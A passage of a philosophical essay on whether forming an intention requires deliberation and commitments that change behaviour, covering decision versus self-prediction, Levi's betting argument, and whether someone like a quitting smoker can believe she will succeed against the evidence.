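# Does forming an intention require deliberation and commitments that change behaviour?

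## What it means to make up one's mind

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. People form intentions constantly, whether to cross a road or to change careers, and rely on one another's intentions when they plan together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of bringing about another, and doing something intentionally. People usually form future-directed intentions by weighing reasons, and these intentions usually change what they go on to do. Philosophers still dispute whether the weighing of reasons and the change in behaviour are part of what forming such an intention is, or only tend to accompany it.

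Suppose Lena has been unhappy at work for a year. On Saturday she still does not know whether she will leave. On Sunday evening, after going over her savings and the job market again, she decides to hand in her notice on Friday. From then on she intends to resign.

On Saturday, Lena may well have wanted to leave more than she wanted to stay, but that was not yet an intention. In *Intention*, Mele (2005) describes Ed, who has been insulted and wants to retaliate more than he wants to let it go. He also infers from his past behaviour that he will probably retaliate. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he has not settled on anything. As Alonso (2024) puts it in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, desire "settles nothing". Lena could want to leave for years and reconsider every weekend, though nothing had changed, and her desire would still be working as desires do. She would have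 to find out her notice period only once she intended to resign.

People can also intend to do things they do not feel like doing. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of exercise. Most philosophers would reply that a reluctant runner lacks the appetite to run but still wants to, in the thin sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it. On that view, every intention involves some desire, but even a strong desire can exist without an intention.

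*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) draws another distinction between predicting and deciding, based on the reasons each one uses. A colleague who knows Lena well might say on Saturday that she will resign, and Lena might agree on the same evidence. That evidence bears on the predictive question of whether she will resign, and answering it gives her a belief about herself. Considerations for and against resigning bear on the practical question of whether to resign. Only Lena can settle that question, and doing so gives her an intention.

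Hope is weaker than either. Lena can hope that she will find the courage on Friday, or that her boss will offer her a better job first, without evidence for it or settling anything. If she had only hoped by Sunday night, she would not have made up her mind.

Concluding that resigning would be best is not enough either. The philosopher Donald Davidson identified intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with this view. People can choose between options they know to be equally good, and they can choose against their own judgement, like a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on. The smoker shows weakness of will, which includes both acting against one's own judgement and giving up a resolution without good reason. Lena would show the second kind if she kept the letter in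 her bag on Friday because the office was pleasant that morning.

Lena's decision is also distinct from the intention it produced. A decision is the event of forming an intention by settling an open question about what to do. Mele describes a view on which this takes only a moment. On this view, students who claim to have been up all night deciding to major in English spent the night deliberating and decided at the end of it. Deliberating means considering reasons for and against an action to settle whether to do it. Lena deliberated on and off for a year, decided in a moment on Sunday evening, and had the resulting intention for five days.

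It is not clear that deciding is something Lena does. Shepherd (2014) presents the difficulty in *Deciding as Intentional Action*: the motives that drive her deliberation leave the outcome open until she decides, so it is hard to say what control she has over which way she goes. One possible response is to treat a decision as a passive event in which a person acquires an intention. The phrase "making up one's mind" would then be misleading, although Lena's question would still have closed on Sunday evening.

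### Dispositions, commitments and permeability

A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the person endorses it. Lena tends to say yes when anyone asks her for help, and she regrets it every time. On the theories of belief and desire that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys, the relevant dispositions include tendencies to behave, to form further mental states and, on some accounts, to have conscious experiences. They cover possible circumstances as well as actual ones. For example, from Sunday night Lena may be disposed to turn down any project that starts next spring, even if nobody offers her one.

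"Commitment" is a harder word because writers on intention use it for different things. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses it for a cluster of dispositions (to leave the question closed, to work out means, to try when the time comes) which, on Alonso's reading, partly constitutes an intention. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* uses a similar notion when it defines intent as "choice with commitment", a definition it takes from a 1990 work by Cohen and Levesque. Alonso himself uses the everyday sense, which is more demanding. Someone who merely intends to resign will drop the plan when a good enough new reason to stay turns up, while someone committed to resigning will keep to it despite some such reasons. Tapınç (2025), in *Knowing Your Commitments in Action*, holds that commitments demand still more, a consistent pattern of action against temptation,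 so a conscious decision is not a reliable way of knowing that one has a commitment.

Here a commitment is what an agent has undertaken to do and what she, or someone else, can fault her for not doing. This sense suits the question better than Bratman's, because if a commitment were just a set of dispositions, it would be empty to ask whether commitments change dispositions. In the sense used here, an agent can still have a commitment after losing the disposition to act on it. Lena might wake on Thursday with no inclination left to hand in anything, and be unable to say why. She would have lost the disposition, but she would still be open to criticism for letting her resolution lapse. Some studies of language models use "commitment" in a much thinner sense, for the point after which the model's preferred action stops changing, which does not imply that the model has undertaken anything.

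Permeability is the degree to which an agent's dispositions change because of, and in line with, the commitments it has made. The definition needs both conditions. Suppose that deciding to resign frightens Lena, so she clings to her job more than before. Her dispositions have changed because of her decision, but not in line with it. Or suppose she learns that the firm is about to close her office, and this alone would have made her leave. Her dispositions now match her decision, but not because of it.

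Philosophers describe making up one's mind in different terms. Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", a pro-attitude being any favourable stance towards an action. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) discusses "resolve internalism", the thesis that intending to do something is internally related to doing it or at least attempting it. *Mind-Making Practices* takes a social view, on which describing ourselves and others in terms of beliefs and intentions helps us "form and regulate our minds" under shared norms, as well as find out what is already there. These claims overlap, but resolve internalism concerns action, while the regulative view covers attitudes of every kind and gives other people a part in regulating them, so an objection to one claim may not affect the others.

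The regulative view also bears on what Lena says. When she tells a friend on Monday that she is leaving, she normally speaks from her decision rather than inferring it from watching herself, which makes her statement an avowal. If her dispositions were barely permeable, her friend might learn little from her avowals about what she will do, even if they were sincere.

Some philosophers would deny that there is a gap here for permeability to bridge. Michael Thompson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, holds that to intend an action is already to be in progress towards completing it, however faintly, rather than to be in a static mental state. English usage offers some support for this, since "Lena is resigning on Friday" sounds natural on Sunday. Mistakes are a problem for his view. A man who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong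 turn still has the intention, but it is odd to say that he is on his way to walking the shortest route. Most philosophers of action treat intention as a mental state, which leaves open how closely that state is tied to behaviour.

### Parts and accompaniments

The claim that a sunburn must be caused by the sun is constitutive, meaning that it describes part of what a sunburn is. A burn from a stove might look identical but would not be a sunburn. A day at the beach often causes sunburn, and sunburn often makes skin peel, but these claims are causal rather than constitutive, because people also get sunburnt in their gardens and some sunburns never peel.

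The sunburn example also shows that a thing's history can be part of what it is. The fact that deliberation comes before an intention therefore does not rule out its being part of forming that intention. A single clear case of sunburn without sun would refute the constitutive claim, whereas a causal claim about what usually happens allows for many exceptions, as long as they remain unusual.

With intentions, the two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because both can be true of the same change. Lena's decision on Sunday may cause her to stop volunteering for long projects, and her disposition to turn them down may from then on be part of her intention. The two claims are compatible because the cause is her decision, which is an event, while the disposition is part of the intention, which is the state that the decision brought about.

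### The thesis and its readings

The thesis that forming an intention requires deliberation and an influence on behaviour combines two conditions. The deliberation condition is that forming an intention is answering the practical question of what to do. The permeability condition is that the answer must be able to change how one is disposed to act. Both are constitutive claims, and both can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, the condition holds of every intention, and on the weak reading, it holds of every agent that can have intentions.

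The strong reading of the deliberation condition is false if someone has a genuine intention that they did not form by answering a question. One possible example is Mele's intention to unlock his office door each morning, an act so habitual that nothing calls for a decision. Alonso argues that some intentions come from unconscious processes that are insensitive to reasons. A defender of the strong reading must reply that these are not really intentions, or that the person answered the question too quickly to notice. The weak reading allows such cases because it requires only the capacity to consider whether to act. Mele describes this capacity when he adds that he might have stopped to consider whether to go in if he had heard a fight inside the office. A counterexample to the weak reading would be an agent that had intentions in the full sense, held to its plans and built on them, but could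 not ask itself whether to do something.

If Lena had decided in a second, on an impulse, she would still, in a sense, have answered the question whether to resign. *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* claims that people form intentions against the background of the question what to do, and derives at least some of the rational constraints on intention from constraints on addressing such questions. This is compatible with very quick answers. A version of the condition that requires an episode of weighing reasons is stronger and therefore easier to refute.

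The strong reading has a subtler version. *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, which is about belief, rejects what it calls the Process Theory, the view that people control their beliefs only when they consciously deliberate and reach a conclusion. It proposes instead that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves acts of reason, whatever their origin. If the same is true of intention, Lena's intention on Wednesday would be her standing answer to the question whether to resign. Mele's intention to unlock his door might then count as an answer too, and examples of habit would count much less against the strong reading. It is uncertain whether the argument does extend to intention, since we judge beliefs by evidence and intentions by reasons for acting.

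An intention that changes nothing would count against the permeability condition. Suppose that after Sunday Lena carries on exactly as before. She accepts a place on next year's planning committee, never looks up her notice period and does not think of the letter on Friday. If she still intended all week to resign, the strong reading is false. Its defenders will say that she never intended to, and the example alone cannot show who is right. The critic needs an independent reason to think she had the intention. The case would be different if she stood outside her boss's office on Friday, letter in hand, and could not bring herself to knock. Her dispositions would have changed, but fear would have outweighed them. A failure to act therefore does not always violate the permeability condition.

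The weak reading can be true even if Lena carries on as before, as long as her decisions can make a difference on other occasions. It would be refuted by an agent that had real intentions although none of its decisions ever changed what it was disposed to do. *Making Up One's Self* (2002) raises a different challenge. It denies that decisions are a means of controlling future conduct, and holds that a commitment determines what a person does only if she renews it when she acts. If so, Lena's decision on Sunday cannot by itself bring about her resignation on Friday. But a decision she renewed on Friday would still move her to act, so the argument counts more against decisions having influence over time than against their having any influence.

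Deliberation and commitment should be assessed separately, because the first concerns how an intention arises and the second concerns what follows from it. Alonso maintains that an intention can have all its basic dispositions towards reasoning and action however it came about. An agent might then acquire the dispositions of someone who has made up their mind without having answered the question of what to do. It might also answer that question sincerely without any change in its dispositions.

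Several kinds of evidence bear on this, some more strongly than others. Conceptual argument can show what a condition implies and whether those implications are credible. Test cases are meant to separate the ingredients, and one good case is enough to refute a strong reading, though people often disagree about whether the intention in the example is real. Experiments can measure how much forming an intention changes later behaviour. Even a large average effect would not establish that this influence is part of what an intention is, but an effect near zero everywhere would make the permeability condition hard to believe on either reading.

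With language models, researchers can repeat one situation many times and compare a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer or action, with what it then does. But the results are hard to interpret. A model that writes a plan and then doesn't follow it could be an agent with impermeable dispositions or a system with no intentions, and only the first would be a counterexample to the permeability condition.

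## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

On Sunday evening, Lena is unsure whether she will hand in her notice on Friday. She goes over her reasons for leaving and decides to leave. Within an hour she is sure that she will hand in her notice, though she has learned nothing new about her character or habits. If forming an intention is answering the question of what to do, then people must be able to settle some questions about their own future by deciding, when anyone else would need evidence to answer them.

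### Certainty without evidence

In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) distinguish the certainty people have about their own actions once they have made up their minds from certainty based on evidence. Ogleznev summarises their thesis as a necessary connection between the first kind of certainty and deciding to do something, intending to do it and doing it intentionally. On their view, if Lena has no idea whether she will resign, she has not decided to. This is a demanding claim, since people sometimes decide to do things they doubt they will manage.

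A year earlier, in *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe had distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how a speaker would justify them. Her example is a man who says that he is going to bed at midnight. A friend who replies that he won't, because he never keeps such resolutions, has made a prediction but has not contradicted his intention. To contradict it, she would have to say that he won't because she is going to stop him.

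Anscombe shows that when the man states his plans, he is talking about the future, just as his friend is. If I say that I am going for a walk and someone else knows that I will not, she knows that the very thing I said would happen will not happen. An expression of intention can therefore turn out true or false like any forecast, even though the speaker neither has nor needs evidence for it.

Richard Moran developed the contrast in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A person answers a theoretical question about herself by discovering a fact she did not know, and a deliberative question by making a decision or commitment. When someone wonders what she is going to wear, she usually has no settled intention to discover, and she ends her uncertainty by choosing. The same words can express either kind of question. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a definite desire that she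 has repressed, or she may still be comparing the options.

Moran also imagines a person who settles a question by tossing a coin and then tosses it again "to make sure". The second toss makes no sense, because the first settled the question only because she let it, not because it was evidence of anything. If she no longer lets it settle the question, a second toss cannot help. Moran grants that people need evidence about their abilities and circumstances when they make plans, but argues that once they have all of it, they still have to decide.

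### Two questions and two sets of reasons

Moran describes the theoretical and the deliberative as two stances that a person can take towards herself. Hieronymi thinks that this sort of language causes confusion and that the reasons people use are enough to tell prediction and decision apart. Her first example contrasts a tennis player who expects to lose a match with one who has decided to throw it. Both have the same view of the future, in which they lose, but the first reached it by considering evidence that her opponent is better, and the second by considering what she would gain by losing.

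The player who expects to lose has answered the predictive question of whether he will lose, while the player who throws the match has answered the practical question of whether to lose. I can ask whether anybody will lose, as Hieronymi does about Luce and Rodney, but I can ask whether to lose only for myself. If I ask whether Rodney ought to lose, my answer is an opinion about him, and he still has to make up his own mind. Hieronymi is tempted to add that in answering the practical question I commit myself to bringing about a change in the world rather than affirm a proposition.

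She allows that some considerations bear on the practical question without being costs or benefits, because they cancel other considerations or make them relevant. On her view, another person's word can also bear on the predictive question without being evidence in the ordinary sense. She also allows that people may settle either question without using any reasons, which will matter for the deliberation condition.

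One objection is that the decision still depends on background evidence. Perhaps Lena can be sure of resigning only because she knows that she usually does what she decides to do. Hieronymi replies that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until something shows them to be wrong, they can go directly from reasons for acting to a view of the future in which they act. She does not defend this reply at length, and it is one of the less secure parts of her account.

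David Velleman's more radical theory treats intentions as predictions that people have a standing motive to make true. If he is right, Lena's intention to resign is an unusual kind of belief about what she will do, and deciding differs less from predicting than Hieronymi thinks. *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* (Peacocke 2018) gives a reason to doubt that intentions are beliefs. It is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the whole sentence could be true. If intentions were beliefs, there should be equally absurd sentences about intending. Peacocke examines five kinds of candidate and finds none with all the key features of the sentence about rain. This evidence is indirect, since the lack of such a sentence might have some other explanation.

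Peacocke does find a likeness between belief and intention in how people know about them. When someone is asked whether she believes something, she normally considers whether it is true. When she is asked what she intends, she normally considers what to do, and in deciding she also learns what she intends. If a friend had asked Lena on Sunday afternoon whether she intended to resign, the natural way for her to find out would have been to think about whether to resign, rather than to check her diary.

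### Knowing that one will be made to decide

Lena's evidence about herself was weak, so her case doesn't rule out that a prediction backed by enough evidence could take the place of a decision. Hieronymi rules this out with a story she adapts from Christine Korsgaard. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and, through them, your behaviour. They promise not to make you do anything out of character. They also tell you that at lunchtime they will have you take a walk across campus, and you believe them.

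You now predict that you will go for a walk, but the prediction does not make you go. If the scientists just moved your legs, you would not be walking intentionally. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and when you decide, you will think about the fresh air or the stiffness in your back. Knowing about the chip gives you excellent evidence that you will decide to walk, but having that evidence is not the same as deciding. More evidence would make you surer of what you will do, but you would still have to decide whether to walk.

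The case works because the prediction is as secure as anyone could want, yet the person still has something left to do. Its one assumption is that you must decide to walk in order to walk intentionally. Hieronymi does not argue for this separately, and someone who thinks people have habitual intentions they never decided on would reject it. But even that critic can accept the narrower result that believing you will do something, however well supported the belief, is not yet intending to do it.

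Philosophers have drawn two further conclusions from the difference between deciding and predicting, and Hieronymi rejects both. One is that people should ignore predictions about themselves when deciding what to do. There are many counterexamples. People write down a password because they expect to forget it. A player might throw a match she expects to lose anyway, to save her strength for the next one. You might set off on your walk early because the scientists will make you go sooner or later and you are tired of waiting. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also concludes that the arguments against using self-prediction in deliberation do not justify a complete ban, though it defends a limit on how people may use predictions of their own bad conduct.

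The other conclusion is that nobody can be certain whether they will perform an action, or even assign it a probability, while they are still deciding.

### The claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

Decision theorists have debated this second conclusion under Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". They state it in terms of credences, which are degrees of confidence expressed as probabilities. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) places Levi and Wolfgang Spohn among those who accept the claim, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who reject it. The paper also raises the possibility that, if agents are free to choose, even an observer with full information could not always predict them. That would limit everyone's predictions, whereas Levi's slogan concerns only the person who is deliberating.

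Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among several options should regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to her taking one option rather than another. On the strong thesis, Lena should not think on Sunday afternoon that she is 60% likely to resign while she is still deciding. She can be certain only that she will do one thing or the other.

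The word "prediction" makes the strong thesis sound milder than it is. Hájek (2016) points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance has not predicted the winner. The strong thesis rules out even such modest credences.

### The betting argument

The best-known argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose you are deciding whether to go for a walk. Walking is worth 10 to you, staying in is worth 9, and you are 90% sure you will walk. Someone offers to sell you a ticket that pays 5 if you stay in. Going by your credence, you have a 10% chance of winning 5, so the ticket is worth 0.50.

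But you also control whether you stay in. Once you own the ticket, staying in is worth 9 + 5 = 14 and walking is still worth 10, so you stay in and collect the 5. Without the ticket you would have walked and got 10, so the ticket was worth 4 to you, eight times what your credence implied.

A ticket that pays 5 if you walk is worth the full 5, because you were going to prefer walking anyway and now it brings you 15. The same calculation with smaller prizes gives different figures again:

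| Ticket | Value implied by being 90% sure of walking | Value to someone who can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 5 if you walk | 4.50 | 5 |
| Pays 5 if you stay in | 0.50 | 4 |
| Pays 0.50 if you walk | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pays 0.50 if you stay in | 0.05 | 0 |

The last ticket is worthless because it raises the value of staying in only to 9.50, and you would still rather walk.

A person's betting rate for an outcome is the highest price she would pay for a ticket divided by its prize. On a traditional view, this rate is her credence, so someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. For the tickets with a prize of 5, your rates are 1 for walking and 0.8 for staying in. These add up to 1.8, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, because exactly one of the two outcomes must happen. For the smaller tickets, your rates are 1 for walking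 and 0 for staying in. These do add up to 1, but they would make you certain that you will walk, and you were only 90% sure.

Spohn made the point more generally in 1977. In the example, you should buy a ticket on staying in whenever its prize exceeds its price by more than 1, which is enough to make up for the lost walk. If a ticket pays 5 and costs 3.90, you gain 1.10, so you should buy it and stay in. If a ticket pays 1.50 and costs 0.60, you gain 0.90 and should refuse it, although it offers much better odds. A person considering an ordinary bet weighs the odds against how likely she thinks the outcome is, but when she bets on her own choice, only the net gain matters. Spohn concluded that betting rates do not apply to a person's own options, and that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things she can do or not do as she pleases.

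Levi starts from the same point but argues differently. Your rate for walking is 1, so if rates are credences, you are certain that you will walk. But by the weak thesis, your options are only the actions that you regard as serious possibilities. Your certainty rules out staying in, so walking is your only option. The same would be true of every decision, because a rational person would always be certain of taking one of the best options and so would have no other options. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out, since there would be no worse option to exclude. Levi finds this result unacceptable, so he denies that people should assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate.

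### What a bet can measure

Hájek blames the assumption that credences are betting rates, which fails whenever placing a bet affects what the bet is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake. His reluctance to pay much for that bet would not mean he had doubted he would sleep before anyone offered it.

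The ticket that pays you if you stay in has the same fault. You were 90% sure you would walk when nobody was paying you to stay in. Holding the ticket gives you a reason to stay in, so the price you would pay for it reflects what you would do once you had it. The ticket changes what it is meant to measure, as a hot thermometer warms the water it is put in. The price therefore doesn't measure how sure you were of walking, but this doesn't show that you had no degree of confidence.

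Levi largely concedes this, and his considered position is milder than his paper's title suggests. He says he always meant the argument to depend on treating credences as betting rates, and he accepts that someone could have credences about her options without contradicting herself. But he says such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, since she could not use them to work out the value of anything.

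Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, attacks the argument at an earlier step. Someone may be happy to take a ticket on walking together with a walk, but be wary of the ticket alone, in case she does not walk after all. Levi answers that a person who is deliberating controls the whole package. The offer of a ticket gives her four options (walk or stay in, with or without the ticket), and if she chooses to buy and walk, she has no reason to doubt that she will walk. Levi is right if she buys the ticket as she is about to leave. But if she buys it at breakfast for a walk at noon, she controls the purchase but has yet to make her decision at noon, and she may reasonably wonder what she will decide. Levi would say that in the second case she is not really deliberating about the walk. That saves the thesis but makes it much less interesting, since a lot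 of deliberation is about what to do later.

Spohn's second argument does not need bets and is harder to dismiss. You choose to walk because 10 is more than 9, and the 90% does not enter into the choice. If a credence never affects what someone chooses, Spohn sees no sense in attributing it to her. Hájek, following Edward Elliott, replies that the same reasoning would also rule out people's preferences about events outside their control. In the standard theory those preferences do not affect choices either, yet people plainly can say which of two such events they would prefer.

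Some theories do use these credences. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with a probability for each option and works out the expected value of each. She then raises her credence in the options that look better than her present mix of inclinations, and repeats the process until one option has a probability close to 1. Deliberating, in this model, consists mostly of changing one's credences about one's own choice. The model is most useful when the value of an option depends on how likely one is to take it, as in games against an opponent who anticipates one's moves. It shows that a coherent theory can include such credences, but it does not show that people think this way when deciding whether to go for a walk.

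Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has evidence of how she will choose. Huw Price, following Frank Ramsey, has argued that from her own perspective she has none. Hájek finds this implausible. Lena knows how she has behaved in other jobs, and her friends can use the same facts to predict her. Hájek adds, following Joyce, that her awareness of her own will gives her evidence that her friends lack, and that this evidence can override everything else. Joyce's point helps most at the end of deliberation, when she is making up her mind. On Saturday, her only evidence is her history and perhaps a slight inclination. But even weak evidence is enough for a rough credence, and the strong thesis does not allow her one.

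The strong thesis also has awkward consequences. In January, Lena might have thought it 60% likely that she would resign within the year. According to the thesis, if she is rational, this credence vanishes when she starts to deliberate and a new one appears when she finishes, even though she has learned nothing when she starts. Most theories of probability allow credences to change only in response to evidence. The thesis would also rule out some credences about other people. Hájek imagines that he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot rationally have a credence about going to Iraq, he cannot rationally have one about whether she will worry. In another of his examples, someone is torn between two university posts when one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. She would naturally think that she is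 now more likely to accept that post, even though she is still deciding.

Price later moved to a more moderate view, on which people who are deliberating may have credences about their choice, but these are "muted" and do not play their usual part in guiding the decision. This seems close to what the arguments support. It also fits Vavova's statement of the original thesis, that it is irrational to take into account evidence about what one is likely to do, because one can have a credence without relying on it. In the walking example, you can be 90% sure that you will walk, but it would be odd to count this as a reason to walk.

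### Certainty before a decision

All of this mostly concerns middling probabilities. Complete certainty could still be a problem, since Levi's weak thesis says that someone who is certain of walking no longer has staying in as an option. Hájek answers that being certain that one won't do something is different from being unable to do it. He can be certain that he will order red wine and still be able to order white. Hieronymi defends certainty in more detail, using what she calls the happy cases, in which people are certain that they will do what they also want themselves to do. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner or take a job, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it, and she can still decide to do it.

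An opponent will say that the person in the happy cases is certain only because she has already decided. Before answering, Hieronymi grants that it is usually unreasonable to make a decision about something that one's efforts cannot affect. Nobody can sensibly decide whether to die someday. This is because nobody's efforts can change the outcome, not because the outcome is certain. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic disease, and no way to change the odds, also has nothing to decide, although she is far from certain what will happen. In the happy cases, the outcome is certain but still depends on the person's decision, and she is certain of it partly because she is certain how she will decide.

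She also grants that deciding whether to walk means choosing between walking and not walking, so the future must be open in some sense. But it only has to be open in the sense that it depends on the decision. When I settle whether two times two is four, I reject the negative answer without having to imagine a world in which it is true. Similarly, a parent deciding whether to reassure a child need not treat failing to do so as a real possibility.

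The opponent's best point is that if Lena predicts her own decision by going over the facts she will find convincing, they are likely to convince her on the spot, and so she will decide. To avoid this, Hieronymi looks for people whose certainty about their decision comes from someone else. Suppose a woman's closest friend tells her, "You are going to adopt a child", and the woman trusts her friend enough to say, "Yes, I know I will". She has still not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she need not forget what her friend told her, and her confidence in her friend should, if anything, grow.

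Perhaps this woman has already decided without admitting it to herself. Hieronymi's other example is harder to explain this way. A man pays the neuroscientists to make sure he decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning he looks at the rain and his warm coffee, and decides to stay on the couch. He remains confident that the scientists will change his mind at 7:30, and when the time comes he thinks he may as well go. His earlier confidence that he would walk cannot have come from a decision to walk, because at that point he had decided not to.

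The example is far-fetched, but it needs only to be possible to refute the claim that certainty and decision always exclude each other. It is less clear that the man deliberates while he is certain, since at 7:25 he might just be waiting for his mind to change. The woman considering adoption is a better example of deliberation, because she keeps weighing reasons while believing that she knows what she will decide. Together the two cases make a good argument against the weak thesis, although a determined opponent could still dispute each one.

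If people can combine prediction and decision this easily, Moran may separate the deliberative and theoretical attitudes too sharply. Corbi (2007) argues that Moran's distinction still retains too much of the Cartesian picture of self-knowledge that Moran wanted to leave behind. In Corbi's view, much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two attitudes happens within deliberation. The theoretical attitude towards oneself then becomes marginal and makes sense only in peculiar and often pathological situations.

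Hieronymi's examples support the first half of this objection better than the second. A would-be whistle-blower who asks whether her resolve will hold is examining herself as part of deciding what to do, as Corbi would expect. But she is also asking a predictive question and answering it with ordinary evidence, which is not pathological. It seems better to keep the two questions distinct, as Moran does, while allowing that people regularly use the answer to one to help answer the other.

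### Settling a question without weighing reasons

The most useful result for the deliberation condition comes from the neuroscientist case, which shows that an agent cannot form an intention merely by becoming convinced that it will act in a certain way. The result is narrow because it excludes only one way of having an intention without settling what to do, but it holds however accurately the agent knows itself. The failure of the betting argument also removes a possible restriction on the condition. If deliberation prevented prediction, an agent would be unable to deliberate about the choices it could forecast. Since the argument fails, an agent can know what it will decide and still need to make the decision.

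Neither result shows that every intention answers a question. Habits and unconscious processes might produce intentions without a decision or a belief about one's own future. Hieronymi's account also doesn't require weighing reasons, since she allows that people can settle the practical question for no reason at all. Her account therefore supports the version of the condition on which forming an intention is settling what to do, but gives much less support to the version on which one must first consider the reasons for and against.

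In her story, the scientists make you decide to walk, and the decision gives you the intention. She also doesn't explore what would happen if they could skip the decision, so that at noon you were settled on walking, ready to look for your shoes and turn down an invitation to lunch, without ever having considered whether to walk. There would have been no decision for a prediction to replace. Whether you would then intend to walk depends on whether an intention must come from answering the question of what to do, or only has to work as if it had.

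## Believing one will follow through when the evidence says otherwise

On Sunday night, Lena had no special reason to doubt that she would hand in her notice, so her certainty was easy to accept. Suppose that on the same evening her friend Marta, who has smoked for fifteen years, decides to quit. Marta throws away her cigarettes and tells her family that she won't smoke again, but she knows that most people who make this decision go back to smoking.

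Recent figures support her claim. *Patterns of disparity* reports that 26.2% of women in Great Britain who had tried to quit smoking in the past year were still not smoking when surveyed. Lasting success is probably rarer, since some had stopped only recently and may have started again. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) report that about half of the adults who smoked in the United States in 2022 tried to quit, and that fewer than 10% succeeded. If this means 10% of all smokers, as the wording suggests, then fewer than about one in five of those who tried succeeded.

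Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what someone in Marta's position should believe about her own future. He calls an action difficult if a person may well fail to carry it out even after seriously deciding to, whether or not it takes much effort. If Marta has never tried to quit smoking before, has no special incentive such as a baby on the way, and has ordinary willpower, then her doctor, who knows all this, should expect her to smoke again. Marta has the same evidence as her doctor, so she seems irrational if she believes she will succeed. But if she agrees with her doctor, she can't sincerely tell her family that she won't smoke again, and they may wonder whether she has really decided to quit.

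Two principles create the problem. The evidentialist principle is that nobody should believe something her evidence makes likely to be false. The seriousness condition is that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. (A matching condition makes a promise sincere only if the person believes she will keep it.) Marta can't satisfy both principles. On Marušić's view, the problem also affects people with much better odds than hers, because even a one-in-three chance of failure makes an outright belief in success go against the evidence.

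He defends the seriousness condition by arguing that someone who seriously decides to do something will plan, talk and act as if she will do it, and that these are the usual signs of believing she will. For example, Marta moves her restaurant booking from the smoking to the non-smoking section, which would make little sense if she expected to be smoking by then. He also argues that people decide in order to settle what they will do, and that Marta has not settled it while she still thinks she will probably fail.

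Marta's booking a table among non-smokers supports Marušić's view less than he thinks. Suppose that sitting there raises her chance of getting through the evening without a cigarette from 50% to 60%, and that she can step outside if she gives in. She should then book the table whether or not she expects to succeed in the long run. Marušić replies that anyone who expects to fail should hedge. But hedging is only worthwhile when she would lose a lot by acting on a false hope, and here she would lose almost nothing. His other argument is harder to answer, because it depends on whether someone can settle what to do without settling what she will do.

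### Promising only to try

Most people first suggest that Marta should decide only to try. Marušić replies that if trying means resisting cigarettes even when she badly wants one, she will probably fail at that too, and if it allows her to smoke whenever she badly wants to, she has hardly decided anything. He told Richard Marshall in an interview that promising to try makes sense when something might prevent you from succeeding, such as a late train. But nothing can prevent you from being faithful to your partner, because you can only fail by ceasing to try. He therefore thinks that someone who promises to try to be faithful is presenting her own choice as a matter of circumstance.

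D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that because promises invite people to rely on them, a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failure will promise only to try. If a friend with an unreliable car promises to try to meet you at the station, you know to consider a taxi. They apply this even when the risk comes from the person's own will. For example, a child in a confessional might promise to try never to lie again, because she is committed to honesty but realises that hardly anybody manages it. A piano student whose teacher demands three hours of practice a day might also promise to try, because she has limited willpower and other things to spend it on. They do criticise a car salesman who promises only to try to hold a car until Monday, since he could easily refuse other buyers.

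The piano student example is a good answer to Marušić's dilemma. She would have broken her promise if she gave up after one dull afternoon, but would arguably have kept it if she stopped after two months because her grades were slipping. Her promise is vague, but it requires much more than practising when she feels like it and less than practising whatever happens.

D'Cruz and Kalef apply their rule mainly to promises. They hold that merely deciding to do something does not usually require the same care about whether one will do it, and that it can even be wise to turn one's attention away from the odds. So Marta could decide outright to quit and promise her family only that she will try. This would be fair to her family, but it leaves open whether she should believe that she will quit.

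### Lower confidence and fewer decisions

Instead of believing outright that she will succeed, Marta might be about 26% confident that she will. Marušić objects that if your friend's train has a 66% chance of being on time, you can't sincerely say that he will be on time, and a promise can't require less confidence than a plain statement. This objection is convincing for promises but less so for decisions, because Marta can decide to quit without telling anyone. For decisions, Marušić has to rely on his claim that a serious decision settles what one will do.

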